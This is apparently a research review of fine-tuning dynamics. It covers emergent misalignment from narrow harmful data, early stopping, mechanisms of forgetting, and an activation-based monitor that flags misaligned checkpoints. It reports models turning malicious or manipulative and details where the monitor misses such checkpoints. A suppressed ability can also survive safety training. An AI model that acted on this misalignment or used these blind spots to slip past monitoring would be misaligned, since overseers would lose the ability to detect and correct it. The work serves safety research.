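In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and mathematical data, each in a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version. They evaluated a checkpoint every two steps, 210 to 281 per run. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, separately for hallucination (making things up) and "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate).

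On misaligned medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and preceded malicious behaviour by 18 to 22 checkpoints. On mathematical data, hallucination passed 60 but malicious behaviour stayed near zero. The last checkpoint alone would have shown the difference between the two subjects, but finding which trait rose first required the intermediate checkpoints.

It is unclear what the lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints measures. At two steps per checkpoint it would be 36 to 44 steps, but Park and colleagues date the onset of malicious behaviour to steps 14–16, so the lead can't be the time between the two onsets. It doesn't match the gap between the peaks either, since hallucination peaked at checkpoints 10–30 and malicious behaviour at 15–40. The order of the two traits is more reliable than the size of the lead.

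*Emergent Misalignment* concludes in its abstract that misalignment "evolves gradually with detectable precursor signals". It suggests that hallucination comes first because a model only has to relax what it learned about accuracy, whereas malicious behaviour requires overwriting its safety training.

A simpler explanation is that both traits depend on the same steady drift but have different thresholds. In the earlier example, a trait with its midpoint at a drift of 2 would reach 50% at step 20, and one with its midpoint at 6 would reach 50% at step 60, so the first would lead by 20 checkpoints without any separate mechanism. This would also explain the mathematical runs if their drift stopped between the two thresholds. Behavioural scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but projecting the activations onto separate directions for hallucination and malice might be.

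### "Overtrained, Not Misaligned"

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked whether a model can learn a narrow task before it becomes broadly misaligned. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one.

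For these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure model was not significantly more misaligned than the secure one:

| Run | Task learning kept | Last safe step, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 98.5% | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 96.6% | 24 |
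| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93.3% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75.1% | 12 |

Stopping there would have kept 93% of the task learning on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. None of this is visible from the first and last checkpoints alone. Averaging over seeds is also risky, since one Qwen3-235B run became misaligned after step 12 and the other after step 24.

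The paper says that misalignment emerges late, but it is late only relative to the task, since step 8 is a fifth of the way through the run. The checkpoints described as "safe" may also already be somewhat misaligned. If misalignment rises smoothly from the start, it becomes statistically significant only once it is large enough to detect in 720 completions, so some of the delay may come from the significance test.

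*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect a smoother relationship. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. The two studies are compatible if the task score levels off while the loss keeps falling. Plotting misalignment against loss for Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints would test this.

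Whether early stopping works also depends on the training data. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test sentences, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No checkpoint kept 90% of the task learning while avoiding misalignment. The test sentences are about harm and safety, so bad medical advice is much closer to them than insecure code is. Some of this misalignment may not count as emergent by Domingues and colleagues' definition.

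For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to checkpoints, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The finished model kept 97.7% of the task performance and lost 76.5% of the misalignment. Because this compares only finished models, it doesn't show whether the lower rate prevented the change or only delayed it.

### What internal measurements would add

Both Park and colleagues and Schreiber and Goldstein measured only behaviour. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, for example, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply. At least three internal histories could produce that curve:

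| Explanation | A misalignment direction before step 8 | Adding that direction to the activations before step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift with a threshold | Already growing | Causes misalignment, with less needed at each later checkpoint |
| A jump in the activations | Flat | Causes misalignment, with about the same amount needed each time |
| A change in the readout | Flat or growing, with no jump at step 8 | Has little effect |

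Early stopping is riskiest under the first explanation, because the last safe checkpoint may be just below the threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein found a hint of this in Qwen3-235B. The early-stopped model looked safe on the ordinary test, but under adversarial prompts it was about as misaligned as the fully trained one. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, however, did no worse under such prompts than the copy of the model trained on secure code.

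In smaller models, internal measures can change before behaviour does. The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* raised an alarm no later than the behaviour changed in 20 of 24 dangerous runs on such models. Measuring Qwen3-235B in the same way up to the last safe checkpoint of each run, steps 12 and 24, would show whether the two runs had reached a similar internal state at different times.

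## Working out what was forgotten

When accuracy on an old task falls during fine-tuning, the model may have lost a feature that the task needs. Or it may still have the feature but represent it more weakly, represent it along a direction that overlaps with other features, or no longer use it correctly in later layers. All four causes can produce the same accuracy curve, but some are much easier to reverse than others.

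### Capacity and readout

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* describes forgetting in terms of the vectors that represent individual features. Feature i has a vector φᵢ, whose length shows how strongly the model represents it. Training can rotate this vector or change its length. The feature's allocated capacity measures how far it has a direction to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i, so the capacity is 1 if φᵢ is perpendicular to every other feature vector. The capacity falls if φᵢ rotates towards another feature (overlap), or if φᵢ shrinks while overlapping with others (fading). A feature can also keep its full capacity while later layers are still tuned to its old direction or strength, which the paper calls readout misalignment.

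Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), active with strengths a and b. The readout for B starts as the vector (0, 1), so its dot product with the activation is b.

| Change | Capacity of A | Capacity of B | What the old readout for B returns | Noise in a new readout for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | b | ×1 |
| B rotates to 30° from A | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.5b | ×2 |
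| B also shrinks to half its length | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.25b | ×4 |
| B shrinks to half its length without rotating | 1 | 1 | 0.5b | ×2 |
| A and B both rotate by 90° | 1 | 1 | a | ×1 |

In the second row, A·B is cos 30° ≈ 0.87, so each capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.57. In the third row, B·B is 0.25 and A·B is 0.43, so B's capacity is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.1875) = 0.25. In the last row, the old readout for B returns the strength of A, but rotating it by 90° repairs it completely.

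A readout perpendicular to A recovers b exactly in the second and third rows, although it amplifies any noise in the activation. The paper is therefore too strict when it says that a perfect linear readout is possible only for a feature perpendicular to all the others. Recovering every feature exactly becomes impossible when a layer has more features than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis says language models do. The fourth row shows that fading leaves capacity unchanged when features don't overlap, so the lengths are worth plotting too.

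### Why tasks that share features interfere

To find out which features move during a new task, the paper analyses a toy model that predicts a label with one readout vector w. One step of gradient descent on the new task changes a feature's vector, on average, by

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ sᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here η is the learning rate, and γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the new readout relies on feature j. The number sᵢⱼ is the average product of the strengths of features i and j on the new data, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's strength and the correct label.

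If feature i is never active on the new data, sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are both zero and its vector doesn't move, though weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, can still make it fade. Suppose the model has a single feature, which always has strength 1, and γ is 1. If the new label is also always 1, the bracket is zero. If the label is unrelated to the feature and averages zero, the bracket is 1, and if the label is always −1, the bracket is 2. The features that move most are therefore those that are active in both tasks but used differently.

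The team then trained a toy model with 80 features and 20 dimensions on five tasks, one after another. Tasks with separate features caused almost no forgetting. When every task activated the same features, the model lost 33% of its performance on old tasks if the features had opposite roles in the new task, 36% if they were irrelevant to it, and 21% if they had the same role. The formula for a single step predicts the most forgetting for opposite roles. The team suggests that irrelevant features led to more forgetting because training on the new task does nothing to preserve them, but the gap of three percentage points is small.

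Refitting the readouts recovered nearly all of this loss when the roles were identical. The feature vectors had grown by about 44%, so the old readouts overestimated them. When the roles were opposite, refitted readouts still lost 16%, even though the features' capacity had increased. Capacity is calculated from squared overlaps, so it stays the same when an overlap changes sign, but a sign change can ruin a readout that relied on two features cancelling out.

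Adding more readouts or more layers made forgetting worse. All these losses are relative to a task's performance just after the model learned it, so measuring them requires a checkpoint at the end of every task.

### An image model that learned five tasks

The same paper applied this framework to a small vision transformer trained on Split CIFAR-10, a set of photographs divided into five tasks with two classes each. Every task had its own output layer. The team saved a checkpoint after each task, trained a crosscoder on all five checkpoints, and followed the five most important features for each task.

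Accuracy on old tasks fell, but overlap between features hardly changed. The vectors of a task's main features grew while the model learned that task and mostly shrank afterwards. For the three middle tasks, comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the peak in vector size.

To test whether misalignment caused the forgetting, the researchers built a new output layer for each old task by adding up the task's feature directions from the later checkpoint, weighting each by its original importance. This restored accuracy for the first task, dogs against trucks, which shares features with the second, cats against cars. It barely helped the other tasks, so the researchers concluded that fading caused most of the forgetting on those tasks.

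A failed repair is weak evidence that the information was gone, because the hand-built layer may have been a poor classifier. Refitting the output layer on labelled photographs would have been a stronger test. The paper calls the results preliminary because of their small scale, and says they may depend on the crosscoder's settings and random seed. The pattern also changed when all five tasks used one output layer, with more overlap and less fading.

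### Facts that a language model can still recover

Forgetting in language models is often recoverable. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

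At each checkpoint, the researchers retrained a copy of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the facts in the test, so it could restore access to those facts but not teach them. Accuracy after this repair stayed near 100% for the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end, when the unrepaired model scored about 20%. Repairing only the last checkpoint would have shown that the facts survived, but not how early the model lost access to them.

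Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it obey any request, which cut its safety score from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This suggests that the safety training had survived, but ten refusals might also teach a model without safety training to refuse. Fine-tuning such a model on the same refusals would settle the question.

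Access to old facts can even return without training on any old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two sets of biographies whose answers came from separate lists, such as two lists of cities. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second set's lists. Recall of the first set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

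In their explanation, the prompts are so similar across people that updates for the new facts push the activations for all the old facts in a common direction, which favours the new answers. The model also rescales each activation to a fixed length before the readout, so a large common shift shrinks the part that identifies an individual fact. Once the model starts to learn the new facts individually, this shrinkage hurts performance on them too, and training reverses the shift. Smaller changes specific to each old fact also build up and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the output scores of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

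They found the same collapse and recovery when they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on invented people with random attributes. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never recovered during training. But removing the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of them, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Much of the apparently permanent loss was therefore also a loss of access. This test needs only the last checkpoint, but only intermediate checkpoints show the collapse and recovery. The evidence comes from one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts may differ in other relevant ways.

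### Fast suppression and slow drift

Continued training can eventually damage the representation too. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then deleted half of its rules and fine-tuned the models on text that followed only the remaining rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules but could still interpret them in a prompt. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more steps.

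Suppressing the behaviour took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while losing the representation took time proportional to 1/η². The second result is expected if random noise in the updates causes the damage, because after t random steps of size η, the squared drift from the start grows as η²t. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppress the behaviour but quadruples the time to lose the representation. At half the learning rate, a run that stops as soon as the behaviour disappears would build up half as much squared drift.

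Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. The last checkpoint of such a run could have an intact or a damaged representation, depending on when training stopped. So if an unwanted behaviour disappears during safety training, that is poor evidence that the model has lost the ability behind it.

### A diagnostic procedure

The following steps separate most of these causes.

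1. Score the old task at every checkpoint, both with answers that the model writes and by the probability it gives the correct answer among fixed options. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that most of the loss after fine-tuning was in tests that require written answers, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable.
2. Fit a probe at the checkpoint where the old task went best and freeze it. Fit another probe at each later checkpoint.
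3. Use a crosscoder to plot the lengths and overlaps of the features on which the task relied.
4. Try to repair several checkpoints by brief retraining. The retraining examples should contain none of the facts or questions in the test. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) puts the usual requirement for a recoverable loss at 50–100 examples and one to three passes through them.
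5. Give the same retraining to a model that never learned the old task. The repair is evidence of surviving knowledge only if this control model improves much less.
6. Where possible, confirm the result without training, by steering with the old feature or by removing the largest direction from each weight change.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Feature vectors | Brief retraining | Likely cause |
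|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Little change | Restores accuracy | Later layers no longer use the feature correctly |
| Falls | Steady | Rotated, with similar capacity | Restores accuracy | The feature moved and the readout did not follow |
| Falls | Falls somewhat | Shorter | Restores part of it | Fading |
| Falls | Falls somewhat | Closer to other features | Restores part of it | Overlap |
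| Falls | Falls to the level of a text-only classifier | Length near zero | Helps no more than in the control model | The feature is gone |

Real runs may combine several of these causes, as the toy model did when tasks shared half of their features and those features were irrelevant to the new task. The loss was 26% with the old readouts and 12% with refitted ones, so the readouts accounted for a little over half of it.

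### Abilities lost between checkpoints

Some abilities appear during fine-tuning and disappear before it ends. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained three Qwen2.5 models with both RL and SFT, saving eight checkpoints per run. They counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong. These made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. (The paper's abstract calls this a share of the final errors, but its formula gives a share of all questions.)

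The highest figures are for GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, and guessing could explain them. A model that guessed independently at eight checkpoints would get 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of the questions right at least once. The Qwen models got 65–81% right at least once. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, where guessing rarely works, the share of questions solved and then lost was 6.4–29.8%.

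A second experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model, either all from the last checkpoint or spread evenly over eight checkpoints. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and by more than 4 points on the 2025 AIME. Extra attempts can't explain the gain, because both methods used 64. However, the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a 19-point gain is about six problems. RL may also have made the last checkpoint's answers less varied without removing any particular skill. Drawing all 64 answers from one middle checkpoint would help distinguish this from forgetting.

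Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning reveals forgetting only on questions that the original model could solve. In 13 published models, between 6.1% and 16.0% of questions on average went from right to wrong between these two points. Only the checkpoints in between reveal questions that a model learned to solve during fine-tuning and then forgot how to solve.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

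In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models by RL or SFT with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. RL left old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT damaged them.

They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

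KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average of log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π₀(y | x) and π(y | x) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer y for prompt x, and the average is over answers from the original model. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier with SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot less than it did with RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, not from the algorithm.

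*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. It also finds that SFT causes less forgetting when it uses answers produced during RL.

Joshi and colleagues argue that poor settings cause much of the forgetting blamed on SFT. In one experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the old abilities. In another, well-tuned SFT matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting. On bar exam questions, though, tuned SFT still did worse than a method that learns from the model's own answers. SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while the other method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Scores taken during training showed that severe forgetting began early,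 so the slow drift in Luo and colleagues' experiment is probably not its main cause.

Circuit analysis hasn't settled the question. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions and measured what share of the attention heads in its original circuit remained in the new one. SFT kept 63.5% after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two. RL kept 69.8% after one pass and 72.5% after two, a partial recovery that comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed. RL also preserved old abilities better despite a larger KL divergence, contrary to what *RL's Razor* would predict.

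These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the circuits contain about half of the model's heads. A random set as large as the SFT circuit would include 46% of the original heads, and one as large as the RL circuit would include 51%. The recovery under RL amounts to about eight heads, which could easily be noise, and ruling that out would require repeated extractions from the same checkpoint. The circuit was for chemistry questions, the new task, so its heads may not be those that support the old abilities. Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe their RL model as a continuation of the SFT model, so this compares SFT with SFT followed by RL.

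### Penalising feature drift

If changes to old features cause forgetting, training could penalise those changes directly. *From Weights to Features* does this with frozen SAEs at three layers. Let dᵢ be feature i's average drift, ignoring its sign. The training loss is

L = L_task + β (1/F) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, dᵢ − ε_s)² + α (1/F) Σᵢ max(0, ε_p mᵢ − dᵢ)²

where F is the number of features. The first penalty applies when a protected feature drifts by more than ε_s, and pᵢ sets how strongly to protect it. The second applies when a feature that the new task uses changes too little, and mᵢ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the task uses it. The weights β and α balance the two penalties against the task.

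One version of the method stores no old data and sets pᵢ = 1 − mᵢ, which protects the features the new task doesn't use. The other stores activations from 200 examples of each old task and protects every feature on those examples. The researchers tested both on Gemma-2 9B with two task sequences, TRACE (eight varied tasks) and MedCL (ten biomedical tasks). The table compares them with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA, which adds a separate LoRA adapter for each task. The scores are averages over all tasks at the end of the sequence, and the changes are relative to each task's score just after the model learned it.

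| Method | Storage per task | TRACE score | TRACE change | MedCL score | MedCL change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 0.379 | −0.185 | 0.482 | −0.185 |
| EWC | 6.5 GB | 0.524 | −0.060 | 0.477 | −0.176 |
| SAE penalty, no old data | 197 KB | 0.539 | −0.041 | 0.501 | −0.134 |
| SAE penalty, stored activations | 1.4 GB | 0.559 | −0.012 | 0.620 | −0.042 |
| O-LoRA | 0.45 GB | 0.627 | −0.021 | 0.509 | −0.067 |

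The version without old data beat EWC on TRACE by only 0.015, which is within the variation between random seeds. Its main advantage there is that it needs less storage. In a test with one seed, both penalties raised the TRACE score, from 0.351 with neither to 0.480 with the first alone and 0.538 with both.

The deepest SAE is at layer 31 of the model's 42, and LoRA also trains the layers after it. Those later layers could stop using a feature correctly even if the penalty preserved it.

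As the toy model would predict, the version without old data gives the least protection to features that both the old and new tasks use, although these are the ones most at risk when the tasks use them differently. Storing old activations raised the final score by 0.119 on MedCL, whose biomedical tasks have more features in common, compared with 0.020 on TRACE.

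## Using the measurements as an alarm during training

The SAE penalty builds an internal measurement into the training loss. A team can instead leave the loss unchanged and use its measurements to decide which checkpoints to test further. This saves the most work when each test takes a lot of time or compute. To test a checkpoint for emergent misalignment, for example, researchers have to generate answers to dozens of questions and have another model judge each one.

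Building such an alarm takes four steps.

1. Fine-tune the model on several datasets, some harmful and some harmless. At each checkpoint, record both the internal measurements and the model's behaviour.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the behaviour from the measurements, and choose the predicted value at which the alarm should go off.
3. In a new run, take only the internal measurements and flag every checkpoint whose predicted value is above this threshold.
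4. Run behavioural tests on the flagged checkpoints, plus a few unflagged ones to estimate how many dangerous checkpoints the alarm misses.

The miss rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints that the alarm misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe checkpoints that it flags. When danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous, an alarm with a 2% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 98 dangerous checkpoints and 198 safe ones, so about a third of its alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, only about 4% would be real.

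### Measuring drift along seven directions

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes an alarm of this kind for four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The alarm tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for the opposite, and paired each prompt with the same 30 questions. This gave them 150 activations on each side, all from one layer at the last token of the input. The trait's direction d is the difference between the two sides' mean activations, scaled to length one. To choose the layer, they added the directions to the activations at several layers and looked for one where this changed the model's answers a lot without making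 them incoherent. They computed the directions from the model before fine-tuning and kept them fixed.

Every ten training steps, the researchers ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, such as a request for advice about loneliness, and averaged the activations. If h̄(k) is this average at checkpoint k, the drift along trait t is

Δₜ(k) = dₜ · (h̄(k) − h̄(0)) / ‖h̄(0)‖

The typical length of activations differs by a factor of about 80 across the models, so dividing by ‖h̄(0)‖ puts them on a common scale. The seven drifts together form the checkpoint's drift vector.

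The seven directions overlap, so their names are only rough labels. At the end of the calibration runs, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the drift vectors. Moving along it mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

### Calibrating on 48 runs

For calibration, the researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly benign mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. Three seeds per dataset gave 48 runs and 624 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the model answered 72 questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

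The researchers then trained a separate random forest for each model to predict the misalignment rate from the seven drifts. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts checkpoints by simple rules, such as whether the drift in honesty is below some value. They also tried ridge regression, which is linear, and gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small trees.

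Calibration takes far more work than monitoring. Calibrating each model took 12 fine-tuning runs and about 11,000 answers, with two judge calls per answer. After that, screening a checkpoint takes 115 short passes through the model and generates no text.

The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if its misalignment rate was above 6%. On the calibration runs, a threshold of 5% scored slightly better on their main criterion, but the monitor missed 16.0% of dangerous checkpoints at that threshold, compared with 8.4% at 6%.

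Five misaligned answers out of 72 are enough to put a checkpoint over the threshold, so labels near the threshold are noisy. By my calculation, a checkpoint with a true rate of 9% would fall below it in about a fifth of tests. A second judge model gave the final checkpoint of all 36 test runs the same dangerous or safe label, but it graded the same answers, so its agreement doesn't reduce the sampling noise.

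### Results on new datasets

The test runs used three datasets that were new to the monitor: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The runs produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The table compares the seven traits with other inputs. For most of these other inputs, it gives the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

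| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of past drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Position on the main drift axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Distance the average activation moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
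| 256 SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven-trait monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and flagged five safe ones. The same kind of random forest missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

The low false-alarm rate depends on the random forest as well as on the traits. With gradient boosting, the seven-trait monitor missed 2.3% of unsafe checkpoints and flagged 11.6% of safe ones. With ridge regression, it missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%, which is worse than several of the alternatives.

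The comparison also puts SAE features at a disadvantage, because the SAE was small, took seconds to train, and encoded only the average activation. Gradient boosting on these features had an AUC of 0.975 and a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, but missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The high AUC means it ranked the checkpoints well, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the dangerous ones.

A larger concern is that the test closely resembled the calibration. The number sequences did not make any model dangerous, so all 24 dangerous test runs involved harmful advice. In the calibration runs, bad medical advice produced every dangerous checkpoint for Qwen and Gemma, and all but at most three for Llama. When the researchers left the medical advice dataset out of the calibration and tested on it, the monitors missed 85% of its dangerous checkpoints for Llama and 100% for Qwen and Gemma.

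A random forest can't predict a rate higher than the highest one in its calibration data, so if no calibration checkpoint is above 6%, the alarm can never go off. In a later test, the researchers removed all harmful advice from the calibration data but added a dataset that encourages reckless sports. The monitors missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints on the advice datasets. The calibration data therefore needs to contain dangerous examples, but they don't have to come from the same subject.

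### Persona vectors

The "evil" direction in the table is a persona vector, a direction for a character trait that researchers find by contrasting a model's activations under opposite instructions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Runjin Chen and others, who found that the shift along such a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much the model shows the trait afterwards. Finding this correlation only requires comparing the models before and after fine-tuning. Chen and others also proposed screening datasets before training by projecting the examples onto the vector, which requires no fine-tuned checkpoint.

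The persona vector's many false alarms don't show that a monitor needs more than one direction. A monitor that used only the honesty direction missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, although this figure doesn't measure false alarms. The persona baseline also used different prompts, and the researchers built its vector from different tokens.

The choice of directions matters more than their number. Tracking honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility worked as well as tracking all seven traits. Tracking harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every dangerous one from Llama.

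### Drift without harm

Harmless fine-tuning also moves a model's activations. The researchers tested whether the monitor was only detecting this movement by having GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt in the reckless-sports dataset. They then fine-tuned every model on the original answers and, separately, on the safe ones. The drift sizes below are approximate lengths of the drift vector at the end of training.

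| Model | Drift, reckless answers | Drift, safe answers | Misalignment, reckless answers | Misalignment, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4% | 0% |

Llama drifted further when trained on safe answers than Mistral did when trained on reckless ones, yet only Mistral became misaligned. The size of the drift alone is therefore not evidence of harm. Within each model, reckless answers caused more drift than safe ones, so this experiment leaves open whether a separate drift limit for each model could work.

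Two other Llama runs are better evidence against such a limit. Both had moved about 0.49 along the main drift axis, but the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the run on insecure code and 29.2% for the run on subtle misinformation. The two runs drifted differently along the seven individual traits. These comparisons need only the first and last checkpoints.

Across all 312 checkpoints of the matched experiment, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints, all close to the threshold. The paired answers may also differ in length or style, which could contribute to the result, as it did in Rao and colleagues' study before they matched the lengths.

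*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise recommends comparing internal trajectories with matched benign runs. Without the benign runs, a team can't tell which changes would happen in any fine-tuning.

### How much warning the alarm gives

The alarm went off before the misalignment rate passed 6% in four of the 24 dangerous test runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. On average it went off 0.4 steps early, with runs ranging from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. These timings depend on the intermediate checkpoints, which have only 72 answers each, so the rate could easily have been recorded as passing 6% one checkpoint too early or too late.

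A team that ran the full behavioural test every ten steps would therefore have found the problem at about the same time. The alarm's main benefit is that the team can skip most of those tests. All five of its false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were still useful.

The lack of advance warning may come from how the researchers trained the monitor. They fitted it to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect monitor would go off when the behaviour reaches the alarm's threshold. A team that wants earlier warning could fit it to the rate 20 or 30 steps later, or set the threshold below the level it considers dangerous. Either change would help only if the activations start to shift before the behaviour does. Both should work in the earlier example of steady drift with a threshold, but not if the activations and the behaviour jump together.

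### When the calibration no longer applies

The monitor usually still ranked checkpoints well when the training setup changed, but the 6% threshold often stopped working. The table's last column shows results after the researchers chose a new threshold using labels from the test runs. A real team wouldn't have those labels, so these figures are optimistic.

| Setting | Missed at 6% | AUC | Missed at the new threshold |
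|---|---|---|---|
| New wording for the trait prompts | 8.8% | 0.984 | 4.6% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.931 | 8.9% |
| Unseen model, Phi-4 14B | 0% | 0.992 | 0% |
| Unseen model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0.832 | 38.2% |

Drift built up over about 60 steps under LoRA. Under full fine-tuning, it had levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start, so checkpoints would have to be much closer together to give any warning. The drift had a similar direction in both cases, which explains why the ranking held.

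The researchers calibrated the monitor on the four smaller models and tested it on the two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen 14B and Phi-4. On Qwen 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and ridge regression missed 34.5%. Recalibrating the random forest on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced its misses to 16.4%, with no false alarms. The monitor worked on Phi-4, so transfer to a new model is possible, but a team can't know in advance whether it will succeed.

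Long runs cause false alarms because harmless drift keeps building up. In runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main drift axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints from a benign instruction dataset. The researchers added a long benign run to the calibration and gave the alarm two more inputs, the step number and the average drift per step. The alarm then caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on risky financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the benign checkpoints for any model. Alarms that added the step number to the full seven-trait profile were less reliable, and one of them flagged 95% of the benign Llama checkpoints.

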